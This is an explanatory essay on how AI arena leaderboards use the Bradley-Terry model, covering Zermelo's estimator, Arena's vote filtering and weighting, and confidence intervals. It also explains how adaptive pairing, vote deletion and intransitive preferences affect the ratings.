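# Bradley-Terry ratings and the choice of pairs in AI arena leaderboards

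## Zermelo's method and how an arena turns votes into ratings

An AI arena is a public website that ranks AI models by vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The site computes a rating for each model from millions of such votes and publishes the ratings in order as a leaderboard. The best-known site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena.

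An arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out in the 1920s for incomplete chess tournaments, in which some pairs of players meet often, some rarely and some never. An arena is a large incomplete tournament. Two hundred models make 19,900 possible pairs, new models arrive every week, and old ones drop out before they can be compared with the new ones.

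Zermelo took the list of games as given and looked for the strengths that best explain the results. A chess organiser can draw up that list before play begins. In an arena, the list grows as results come in, and the people who shape it include the platform's staff, the voters, and developers with a strong interest in a high rating. Whether the ratings are still sound, or can be pushed up or down by influencing which models are paired, depends on how they are calculated.

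### The broken-off tournament

Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, started from ordinary tournament practice. Each player met every other player a fixed number of times, usually twice, with alternate colours, and the organisers ranked the players by games won, counting a draw as half a win. Zermelo accepted this method where people wanted only a ranking, but objected that it "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", in which the players have not all played the same number of games (quoted from the English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, 2001).

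Win totals are unfair to a player who leaves halfway, because that player has had fewer chances to win. Percentages correct for this but ignore the strength of the opposition, and 60% against masters and 60% against beginners are different achievements. A fair comparison has to account for the opponents' strength, which is unknown until they have been rated too. The statistician Mark Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (2013) that Zermelo's paper is mainly about unbalanced schedules of this kind.

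Zermelo's way out was a probability model. Each player has one positive number, a playing strength (*Spielstärke*), and the strengths fix the odds of every game:

```
P(i beats j) = strength(i) / (strength(i) + strength(j))
```

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Doubling every strength changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths.

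The next step is to estimate the strengths from the results. For any proposed set of strengths, we can calculate the probability of the observed results. If i beat j seven times and lost three times, that pair contributes P(i beats j)⁷ × P(j beats i)³. The product over all pairs is the likelihood. Zermelo's estimator is the set of strengths that maximizes it, now called the maximum-likelihood estimate.

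Finding the maximum takes a little calculus. One takes the logarithm of the likelihood, differentiates it with respect to each strength and sets the result to zero. *The Zermelo Model, Tournament Graphs, Laplacians*, an article on the site of a chess-pairing program, goes through the derivation line by line and arrives at a condition with a plain meaning: at the maximum, each player's actual number of wins equals the number that the model predicts from that player's schedule. No formula gives the strengths directly, because each depends on all the others. Zermelo solved the equations by repetition. Start with any positive strengths, and replace each by

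```
new strength(i) = wins(i) / sum over opponents j of
                  [ games(i, j) / (strength(i) + strength(j)) ]
```

then do the same with the new values until they stop moving.

The only facts about a player that the formula uses are the total number of wins and the number of games against each opponent, so it makes no difference which opponents the player beat. With the schedule held fixed, beating the champion and losing to the weakest entrant counts the same as the reverse. This loses no information if the model is true, because the discarded detail is pure chance. If the model is false, the detail may have been informative, and the schedule considerably affects the ratings.

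### Three players, two pairings

Suppose A beats B by 7 games to 3, B beats C by 6 to 4, and A and C never meet. Counting wins ranks B first, with nine to A's seven, only because B played twice as many games.

Zermelo's method starts with all three strengths set to 1. A has 7 wins in 10 games against an opponent of equal strength, so A's new strength is 7 / (10/2) = 1.4. B has 9 wins from two sets of 10 games and gets 9 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 0.9. C gets 4 / (10/2) = 0.8. The order is already right, but the gaps are too small, and further rounds widen them.

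| Round | A | B | C | A's predicted chance against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 70% |
| 3 | 1.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 74% |
| Limit (as a ratio) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 78% |

The limit exactly reproduces A's 7 to 3 result against B and B's 6 to 4 result against C (a ratio of 3 to 2). It also gives A a probability of 7/9, or about 78%, of beating C, although the two never played.

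That forecast depends entirely on results against B. If B had beaten C 8 to 2 instead, the ratio of A to C would have risen from 3.5 to 9.3, and A's predicted chance against C from 78% to 90%, without A playing another game. In an incomplete tournament, ratings depend on chains of common opponents, so games between two players can change the rating gap between two others.

Zermelo's iteration is slow. *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (M. E. J. Newman, 2023) regroups the terms of the same equation into an iteration that reaches the same strengths, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. An arena's choice between the two iterations affects only computing time.

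### When there is no answer

Zermelo proved that the maximum exists, and is unique up to the common scale, only if no group of players is unbeaten against the rest. Newman states the same condition in terms of a network. If each game is an arrow from winner to loser, it must be possible to get from any player to any other by following the arrows.

The condition can fail in two ways. The first is that a player wins or loses every game. If A beat B 10 to 0, raising A's strength would always make that result more probable, so A's estimated strength would grow without limit. Likewise, the estimate for a player who loses every game falls to zero. The second is that two groups have never met. The results then determine the ratios of strengths within each group, but any ratio between the groups fits equally well. A common ranking therefore requires a connected comparison graph, in which a line joins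 every pair that has met, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A connected graph is not sufficient, because its lines do not show who won.

Newman describes a common fix, which gives every player two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Each player is then linked to all the others in both directions, so the strengths are finite. A drawback is that an unbeaten entrant's rating depends partly on games nobody played. The problem mostly disappears with large numbers of votes. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, and a model with that many will almost always have lost some.

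### New York, 1952 and the chess scale

Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924, in which each of eleven masters played every other master twice. Because every pair met equally often, the order of strengths must match the order of scores, so the method could add only the distances between players. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a note in a journal of educational measurement, reports that modern software gives the same values as Zermelo's when it counts draws as half-wins. According to the note, Zermelo saw that his model can handle unplayed games and link separate tournaments, but he should have stressed that the ratio of two strengths is the odds of one player beating the other, and he missed the advantage of logarithms.

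Few people noticed Zermelo's paper. According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians learned of it only in the mid-1960s, through John Moon and Leo Moser, two mathematicians at the University of Alberta. By then Bradley and Terry had independently rediscovered the model in a 1952 paper on comparing experimental treatments two at a time. They did see that taking logarithms turns multiplication of strengths into addition, so differences between logarithms can serve as distances on a scale.

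Rating points are these logarithms converted to the units used in chess, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of natural logarithm is about 174 points. In the example, A is 147 points above B and B is 70 above C, which puts A about 218 above C. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other ratings. A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning only 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

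The chess scale comes from the rating system of Arpad Elo, and people often call arena scores "Elo scores". Elo's system uses the same curve from rating gap to expected result, but it computes the ratings differently. After each game it adjusts the two players' ratings and leaves everyone else's alone:

```
new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)
```

Elo ratings depend on the choice of a constant, K, and on the order of games. If two players start level with K at 32 and each wins once, the winner of the first game gains 16 points, then loses about 17.5 in the second, because losing to a lower-rated player counts as a mild upset. The winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead. Zermelo's estimator uses all the games together and rates the two players equally, regardless of order.

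Dependence on order is useful for rating human players, because they improve and decline and their recent games tell more about them. A model's ability stays the same unless its developer changes it. Chatbot Arena moved from Elo's updating to a joint Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The researchers whose work the article describes found that Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings. They also found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that a new model could look stronger than its record warranted. Having few comparisons makes a rating noisy, but noise alone lowers as many new models' ratings as it raises, so a systematic advantage needs some further cause, such as publishing only the models that scored well by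 chance.

### Arena as a business

Arena reported in mid-2026 that more than 10 million people used the site each month and that users had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much lower figure of just over 10 million evaluations. Arena's vote count is more plausible, because LMArena had already counted 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026. The votes cover text, images, video, web development and search, so no single leaderboard uses all of them.

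The site is free to visitors. Since September 2025 the company has sold detailed analyses of model performance, drawn from its users' activity, to AI developers and other firms. Its paying customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks. Arena announced in *$100M in eight months* that this business had passed $100 million in annualised revenue. But the company's chief executive, cited by Constantin, says customers pay for what they consume, so the income does not recur automatically as a subscription would. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

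### From a prompt to the leaderboard

Arena's ratings come from votes in battles. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor enters a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same two models and vote at any point. After the vote, Arena reveals the names and draws a new pair for the next prompt, even within the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the ranking if they are cast after the names appear or in the Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the two models themselves.

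Arena removes some votes before it calculates ratings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a public record of changes in method, describes several filters. In July 2025 the company strengthened two of them. One discards most copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. The other drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. A filter added in September 2025 removes users whose voting looks statistically anomalous.

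Ties made up over a third of the votes in Chatbot Arena data that researchers had studied by 2025, but the Bradley-Terry model does not allow for them. Newman writes that the simplest treatment is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as in chess. This keeps the equations the same but changes what a rating gap means. If A is rated 218 points above C, the 78% is now A's expected share of the points, with half a point for each tie, and A's share of outright wins may be much lower. Frequent ties between two models also bring their ratings closer together.

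Arena fits the model to all the remaining votes at once. On most boards it adds terms for the style of an answer, much as a sports statistician would add one for home advantage, so that a model's published strength does not include what it gains by presentation. LMArena released the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, and anyone can run it on the portion of the votes that the company publishes. (Some newer boards work on other lines. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, scores models on signals such as retries and users' disapproval as well as on votes.)

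Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted each battle in the fit in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear, so that heavily shown models do not dominate. In the pure form of this scheme, if one pair has 10,000 votes and another has 100, each vote in the smaller set counts a hundred times as much. The weight also magnifies the effect of chance fluctuations in those 100 votes. Arena acknowledges that the change widened its confidence intervals and produced more ties in rank.

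A confidence interval is the range of ratings compatible with the votes at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. Arena used to calculate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples of the votes, refitting the ratings on each and measuring the spread of the results. It now uses a formula from large-sample theory that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. In the three-player example, A leads C by 218 points, but that estimate relies on only ten games between A and B and ten between B and C, and the uncertainties of the two links add up. A rough 95% interval for A's lead runs from 104 points behind to 539 points ahead. Direct games between A and C would narrow the interval faster than the same number of extra games on either link alone.

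Arena uses the intervals to derive a range of ranks for each model. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals reach above its lower end. For example, if a model's interval runs from 1,494 to 1,506, one rival's interval starts at 1,508, and five others overlap the model's own, its rank is between 2 and 7. The intervals and rank ranges measure random variation in the votes, assuming the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and do not widen to account for someone selecting which pairs to record.

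### Who decides which pairs meet

The platform has the most direct control over the choice of pairs, because it draws the two models for each battle. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes the battles as randomised and also proposes sampling algorithms meant to reach a reliable ranking with fewer votes. Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. A public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still gave an example of such adjustments, "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". In an earlier reply to critics, Arena said that it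 shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors have a better time.

Models lead because of the votes they have already won, so a rule that favours leading models lets earlier results influence which models are paired next. This is called adaptive pairing. Arena can also retire a model, for instance when its developer has a newer one in the same series or when several others are cheaper and better. Past battles against a retired model stay in the calculation, but no new ones are added.

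Developers choose what to enter, and they can submit several unreleased variants under code names. They can withdraw an unreleased variant before its test is complete, but not a public model, for which Arena finishes the test and publishes the score. They can also end a model's participation in the arena by shutting off access to it, although Arena removes models that go offline within 30 days of launch.

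Voters influence the record by what they ask and whether they vote. A model that is strong at programming does better in a month when many programmers visit. A visitor who finds two answers equally dull may leave without voting, and the battle then goes unrecorded. It is hard to tell from Arena's totals how often this happens. They show more than eight conversations for every vote, but many of those were in Direct mode, where a visitor talks to one chosen model and normally has nothing to vote on.

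Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of Direct sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted the votes. It discards battles in which the visitor skips the vote. These sessions bring longer and harder prompts. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had chosen to talk to, even though the models in the battle were anonymous. Arena corrects for both biases with extra terms in the fit.

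Rated models do not appear to choose their own opponents in any arena. At Arena, the platform draws the pairs and does not count votes on pairs that visitors pick. Chemistry Arena, a small site for chemistry questions, uses a different rule, described in its *Transparent & Open*. The first two models to finish their answers meet first, then winners face winners and losers face losers. A model's speed and results therefore both affect which opponents it meets, but the site's operators wrote the rule.

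Fang and colleagues point out that statistical analyses of the Bradley-Terry model usually treat results as independent once the list of pairs is fixed, which tacitly assumes that nobody chose the pairs based on the competitors' strengths. Arena departs from that assumption by showing leading models more often. It says in its policy that its weighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Weights can compensate for showing one pair more often than another, but they can't supply votes for a pair that never met or a battle that a visitor abandoned.

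## Theory: adaptive pairing when the Bradley-Terry model is true

Suppose that every model has one strength and that voters choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. An arena can then use earlier votes to decide which models meet next without distorting the ratings in the long run, even though a model's schedule depends partly on its luck. This holds provided that the arena keeps every vote and continues to link every model to the rest. In shorter runs some bias remains, and the usual confidence intervals can miss the true values more often than they should.

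### Why the pairing rule cancels

Under adaptive pairing, the record whose probability Zermelo's estimator maximizes consists of pairs as well as votes. At each step the platform draws a pair, with a probability that may depend on everything recorded so far, and a visitor then votes:

```
P(record) = product over votes t of
    P(pair t | earlier pairs and votes) × P(vote t | pair t, strengths)
```

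The likelihood of each vote is the probability that the platform chose that pair, given the earlier votes, times the probability of the result, given the pair. Only the second factor depends on the models' strengths, because the platform chooses pairs using only the earlier votes. For a complete record, the first factors therefore multiply to a constant, and the full likelihood is that constant times the likelihood Zermelo wrote down for a fixed list of games. A constant factor does not move the maximum, so the ratings are the same as if the pairs had been fixed in advance.

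The results in the earlier three-player example would still give strengths in the ratio 7 to 3 to 2 if the organiser had arranged the games between B and C only after seeing A win, and would otherwise have sent A to play C. The sampling rule in *Chatbot Arena* is also adaptive, showing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. It cancels in the same way because it uses only information in the record.

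The same argument applies beyond contests. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, and *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) uses the same step for a wider family of models with yes-or-no outcomes. The step is to write the joint log-likelihood of choices and outcomes as the usual log-likelihood plus a term that does not contain the unknown parameters.

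If the organiser paired models using private knowledge of their strengths, the first factor would depend on those strengths, and leaving it out would waste some information. The second factor would still be correct, because the probability of a vote between two given models would not change. Problems arise only when the choice of pair, or the decision to record the vote, depends on something that predicts the vote better than the two strengths do.

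### What convergence requires

The same factoring explains why the estimate approaches the truth. For each vote, the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the probability of a win under the true strengths averages zero given the past, however the platform chose the pair. These differences therefore tend to cancel as votes accumulate. The estimator requires every model's predicted wins to equal its actual wins, and with enough votes, only strengths close to the true ones can meet this requirement.

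Every part of the comparison graph needs enough votes, including the links between groups of models. A vote on a pair adds information p(1 − p) about the gap between the two models, where p is the probability that the first one wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a match that one side wins 99% of the time. Suppose an arena has two groups of models with a million votes inside each group but only 100 votes between them, all on evenly matched pairs. The 95% interval for the gap between the groups is then about 68 rating points either way, however many votes the arena adds inside the groups. With 10,000 votes between the groups, it would be about 7 points either way.

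Statisticians have proved convergence for several adaptive schemes. *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response* (2019) shows that when an algorithm uses interim estimates to choose each new observation, the final maximum-likelihood estimate converges whichever interim estimates it uses. For linear models, *Strong consistency and optimality for generalized estimating equations with stochastic covariates* (2017) extends a condition that Lai and Wei published in 1982. Information about the least-known combination of parameters must grow faster than the logarithm of the information about the best-known combination, raised to a power slightly above one. This is usually easy to meet, since the natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16, but it fails if the number of comparisons between one group of models and the rest stops growing. The Bradley-Terry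 model is not linear, so the condition is a guide for arenas rather than a proven result.

Some adaptive rules stop collecting data on some options. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, simulated a greedy rule that always samples the option with the highest average so far. If the best option starts badly, the rule may never return to it, and its average then stays too low. In the simulations, the bias of the best option levelled off instead of shrinking to zero. Under a rule that also favours options with few observations, that bias quickly disappeared. An arena that stopped showing a model after a poor first week would likewise leave its rating too low if those early results were unlucky.

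Other theorems address how many pairs must meet when there are many models. The standard set-up includes each possible pair among n models in the graph at random, with the same probability. Fang and colleagues trace how far researchers have lowered that probability while still proving that all the estimated strengths converge together as n grows. Simons and Yao proved this convergence in 1999 for the case in which every pair meets. Han and colleagues lowered the required probability to order (log n)³/n in 2020, and other work has lowered it to order log n/n.

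For 200 models, ignoring the constants that the theorems leave open, the first of these orders would mean about 74% of all pairs. The second would mean about 2.6%, which is roughly 530 of the 19,900 pairs, or about five opponents per model. Random pairing can't go much lower without leaving some models with no opponent. At 1.3% of pairs, about 14 of the 200 models would have none.

Real comparison graphs are less even than random ones, and their error bounds depend on bottlenecks. Theorists measure these with the Cheeger constant, which is roughly the smallest share of any group's links that lead outside the group. A related measure, the spectral gap, is near zero when a graph almost splits in two. Fang and colleagues report a gap of 0.053 for professional tennis, where players of different generations meet only through chains of others, and 0.665 for a simulated random graph of similar size.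 Arenas resemble tennis because old models leave before new ones arrive. Theorems that also justify the usual confidence intervals typically require some balance between the best-connected and worst-connected models.

Neither set of theorems fully covers an arena where models keep arriving and the platform pairs them adaptively. The results on adaptive choice assume a fixed number of parameters, while the results on sparse graphs cover a growing number but do not allow for adaptive pairing. The factoring argument gives good reason to expect convergence in such an arena, but these theorems do not prove it.

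### Bias in short records

An estimate that converges to the truth as matches accumulate can still be biased after a finite number of them. The smallest example has one model that wins exactly half its matches.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of winning each match. Its developer enters it for one match and plays a second only if it loses the first. The estimated win rate is then 100% half the time (a single win), 50% a quarter of the time (a loss and a win), and 0% a quarter of the time (two losses), so the average estimate is 62.5%. If a platform instead gives the model a second match only when it wins the first, half the records are a single loss, a quarter are a win and a loss, and a quarter are two wins, so the average estimate is 37.5%.

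| | Developer stops after a win | Platform gives a second match only after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Records and their chances | W ½, LW ¼, LL ¼ | L ½, WL ¼, WW ¼ |
| Average estimated win rate | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Wins per repetition | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Matches per repetition | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All wins divided by all matches | 50% | 50% |

Every match is included in both cases. The bias comes from averaging the win rates, which gives a record of one match the same weight as a record of two. The developer's one-match records are all wins, and the platform's are all losses. Pooling the matches from a thousand repetitions gives about 750 wins in 1,500 under both rules, which is the true rate of one half.

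Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that this is general. As long as the decision to continue uses only past results, the expected number of wins equals the true rate times the expected number of matches. It follows that

```
bias of the win rate = − covariance(win rate, matches) / expected matches
```

If good luck leads to more matches, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low on average. The estimate is too high on average if good luck ends the record early. If a more patient developer plays until the first win, however long it takes, the average estimate for the same 50% model rises to 69.3%, but the pooled rate is still one win in two matches.

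Nie and colleagues had already proved the downward bias for a large class of sampling rules. Their theorem requires that a higher average never make an option less likely to be sampled next, and that an option that is passed over not influence the choice among the others. Many common rules meet both conditions. The bias arises because an option with a lucky start gets more observations, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an option with an unlucky start gets few, so its average stays low.

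In their smallest example, two options get one trial each, and whichever does better gets a third trial, with ties going to the first option. If both succeed half the time, each has an expected average of 43.75%, which is below the true 50%. Two models that meet only each other cannot both be underestimated in this way, because one model's win is the other's loss. If a platform shows A against B more often after A has won, A's win rate in that pairing is biased downwards and B's is biased upwards by the same amount. The theorem therefore does not imply that an arena underrates all its models.

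Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, because that paper covers only a fixed option examined at a fixed time. They separate three decisions that can depend on the data: what to sample next, when to stop, and which option to report. Sampling more of what looks good biases the average downward, while stopping when results look good and reporting the highest-scoring option both bias it upward. Together, the net bias can be positive or negative. They prove that it is positive for one well-known sampling algorithm that stops on its own criterion and reports the winner.

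Because a correlation cannot exceed one, the bias in the formula is at most the standard error of the win rate times the relative variation in the number of matches. If a model's vote count varies by 20% from all causes, including luck, the bias is at most a fifth of a standard error. For an evenly matched model with 1,000 votes, that limit is about 0.3 percentage points, or 2 rating points. This bias is a concern for new models with few votes, but much less so for established ones.

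### Intervals under adaptive pairing and repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the estimate would follow a bell curve over many repetitions, and that the interval is computed once, at a time fixed in advance. Adaptive pairing can violate the first assumption, and a live leaderboard violates the second because it keeps recomputing the interval.

As before, a model has a true win rate of 50%. A platform collects 100 votes and adds 900 more only if the model is ahead. The estimates average about 46% and vary widely in the runs that stop early, while those in the runs that continue average about 50.4% and vary little. The combined estimates have a long tail on the low side, so no single bell curve fits them.

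The founding paper of Chatbot Arena gives conditions under which its intervals for win rates are valid in large samples. The probability of showing each pair must stay above some positive floor and converge to a limit. A pair whose model has retired violates the first condition, since its probability drops to zero. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, obtain valid intervals with a central limit theorem for martingales, which are sums whose next step averages zero given the past. Their method combines human votes with predictions from an AI judge. They also prove that if the judge is imperfect, the platform must continue some random sampling of pairs. Their target gives every pair equal weight and does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, so estimating it requires fresh votes on every pair, not just a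 connected graph.

These intervals are valid only at a single time chosen beforehand. Looking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce an error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect in a simulation with six equally good models answering 2,000 benchmark questions. With the error rate for the ranks set at 5% and a single planned look, the standard methods made a false statement in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the test. With 200 looks, the rates were 30% and 51%. Exact ties are the hardest case, and the rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7% when the closest models differed by 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

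Readers can check Arena's leaderboard on any day, so its intervals have the same weakness. How much this matters is harder to judge. For two independent estimates of equal precision, Arena's rule that intervals must not overlap is stricter than a direct test at the 5% level and would wrongly separate tied models about 0.6% of the time at a single look. This offsets part of the increase in errors from repeated looks, but Arena also compares hundreds of models at once, which creates more chances for error.

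Anytime-valid methods remove the restriction to a single look. They measure evidence by the balance of an imaginary gambler. To test the claim that A is no better than B, the gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fifth of the balance on A at every vote. A win for A multiplies the balance by 1.2, and a win for B multiplies it by 0.8. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the balance does not grow on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 5%. An analyst can therefore check the balance after every vote, stop at any time, and reject the claim if the balance has reached 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim over the whole run.

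Adaptive pairing does no damage here because it cancels from the likelihood. The balance of the bet on A against B changes only when that pair appears, and the bet is then fair or unfavourable regardless of why the platform showed the pair. Statisticians call such a balance an e-process.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the arena setting, in which people vote on pairs of models and the system uses past results to choose the next pair. Its ranking method, SERPANT, tests every ordered pair of models and limits the probability of ever making a false ranking claim. It chooses comparisons through a kind of tournament and can stop early on pairs it has already settled. It can also certify which models belong in the top few.

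Testing many pairs calls for a stricter threshold. Khosravi and Huo report that Gu and colleagues divide the permitted error equally among all the ordered pairs. With 200 models there are 39,800 ordered pairs, so the balance must reach about 800,000 instead of 20. Because a successful gambler's balance grows exponentially, the number of votes needed rises much less than the threshold does. If A wins 60% of the time, the balance typically reaches 20 after about 150 votes and 800,000 after about 675. Close pairs still need many more votes. For a lead of 10 rating points, reaching 800,000 would take about 33,000 votes on that one pair, even with a perfectly tuned stake.

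Khosravi and Huo's own method saves some votes by inferring that A is no better than C when A is no better than B and B is no better than C. In their simulations, it certified about 7% more true orderings than equal division after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000. It produced a false statement in 1.6% of the runs with six tied models and 200 looks. The method applies to benchmarks on which all models answer the same questions, not to battles. SERPANT covers battles, but assumes that prompts are always drawn independently from the same population. This assumption matters only if preferences differ by type of prompt, so that a model no longer has one strength for all prompts.

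Anytime-valid intervals are usually wider than ordinary ones at the same early, planned look at the data. Arena's ordinary intervals are already wide on its smaller boards. Sargent and colleagues found that in October 2026 the top model on the mathematics board had possible ranks from 1 to 29.

### Dropping a vote after seeing it

The results so far depend on keeping every record. In the small example, the developer stopped after a win but kept the records with two losses. Suppose the developer now deletes those. Half of all repetitions then leave a single win, a quarter leave a loss followed by a win, and the rest leave no record. That averages 0.75 wins and 1 match per repetition, so the pooled win rate is 75% instead of the true 50%.

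The likelihood shows why. If the chance that a vote enters the record depends on how it turned out, an extra factor attaches to the vote itself and cannot move into the pairing rule. For any one pair,

```
recorded odds = true odds × P(keeping a win) / P(keeping a loss)
```

If a record keeps every win of an average model but only half its losses, the model appears to beat evenly matched opponents 2 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. More votes make this estimate more precise but don't remove its bias, whereas the short-record bias in the previous examples fades as votes accumulate.

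Showing leading models more often and retiring a model while keeping its old votes are both non-random, but they select on past results and so cancel from the likelihood. A visitor who leaves because both answers are dull removes a vote without favouring either model, as long as the visitor would have been equally likely to leave whichever answer was slightly better. But a visitor who votes only when a favourite seems to have won changes the odds in the recorded votes.

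Arena's filter for anomalous users can in principle bias the ratings, because which votes it discards depends on the votes themselves. If it mostly removes dishonest votes, it may well remove more bias than it adds, but that depends on how often it also removes votes from honest users with unusual tastes.

Anytime-valid methods do not protect against deleted data. Ville's inequality applies to a gambler who reports every bet, and one who can delete losing bets can show any balance. Khosravi and Huo make the same point about whole entries, noting that such guarantees cover the choice of when to stop or report one evaluation, but not the choice of which of several model variants to disclose. A developer who publishes only the best of several scores is selecting on the outcome, even if every vote behind the published score is genuine and none are missing.

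An outsider also cannot detect the deletion from the recorded votes on a pair, because a model that wins two-thirds of its matches produces the same data as one that wins half but has half its losses missing. With a log of every battle the platform showed, including those without a vote, an outsider could count the results missing from each pair but could not tell which model would have won them.

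## Theory: when preferences do not fit the model, opponents decide the rating

The argument that adaptive pairing leaves the ratings sound assumed that one strength per model gives the odds of every battle. Real preferences can be more complicated. The 19,900 win rates between 200 models need not follow a pattern, whereas a set of ratings has only 199 independent gaps to adjust. Fang and colleagues describe this small number of parameters as both the appeal of the Bradley-Terry model and its main limitation. When the win rates do not fit the model, which statisticians call misspecification, no set of strengths reproduces them all. Zermelo's estimator then produces a compromise, and the pairing rule determines which pairs count most in it.

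With unlimited votes, the estimator converges to the strengths at which, for every model i,

```
sum over opponents j of
    share(i, j) × [ true win rate(i, j) − predicted win rate(i, j) ] = 0
```

where share(i, j) is the fraction of all battles that are between i and j. This is Zermelo's old condition that predicted wins must equal actual wins. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, every bracket can be zero and the shares make no difference. Otherwise some brackets are positive and others negative, and the shares determine how they cancel.

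Arena defines its score equivalently as the strengths that best predict votes over a given distribution of battles, so the mix of pairs is part of the definition. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, lists unbiased sampling of pairs among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. As votes accumulate, however, this assumption matters only if the model's other assumptions fail.

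### Three models in a cycle

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, each model wins half its battles, and all three get the same rating.

Now suppose the platform never pairs A with C. The estimator can then fit the two remaining pairs exactly. A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, or about 70 rating points, so A is rated about 70 points above B, and B about 70 above C. A therefore ranks first, about 141 points above C. This gap implies that A would beat C 69% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time.

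If the platform instead never pairs A with B, then B is rated 70 points above C, and C 70 points above A. A is now last, 141 points below B, a model it beats, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More votes would only narrow the confidence intervals around the ratings produced by either pairing rule.

A pair doesn't have to be missing altogether for this to happen. If the other two pairs are equally common, A's lead over C depends on how often those two meet:

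| Battles between A and C, relative to each other pair | A's lead over C |
|---|---|
| None | 141 points |
| One tenth as many | 105 points |
| Half as many | 35 points |
| Equally many | 0 |
| Twice as many | −28 points |

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved the general result in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*. For any fixed mix of pairs that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of final ratings, meaning ratings that are no longer expected to change, and it is also the maximum-likelihood solution. But unless rating gaps add up consistently along every chain of opponents, at least two mixes lead to different final ratings.

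Their proof works like the example. When the comparison graph has just enough lines to connect all the players, only one path joins any two of them, and the rating gap between those two is the sum of the gaps along it. If two paths give different sums, an organiser can choose the rating gap by choosing the path. Mixing the two sets of comparisons in different proportions gives a continuous range of ratings. Hamilton and colleagues suggest this also explains why ratings sometimes fail to settle under adaptive pairing, where the ratings alter the mix of comparisons, which in turn alters the ratings.

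### Misfit without a cycle

Preferences can be free of cycles and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The mildest common requirement is weak stochastic transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines it to mean that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must also beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A's win rate against C to be no lower than either of the other two. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because the first two win rates determine the third. If both are 60%, A must beat C about 69% of the time.

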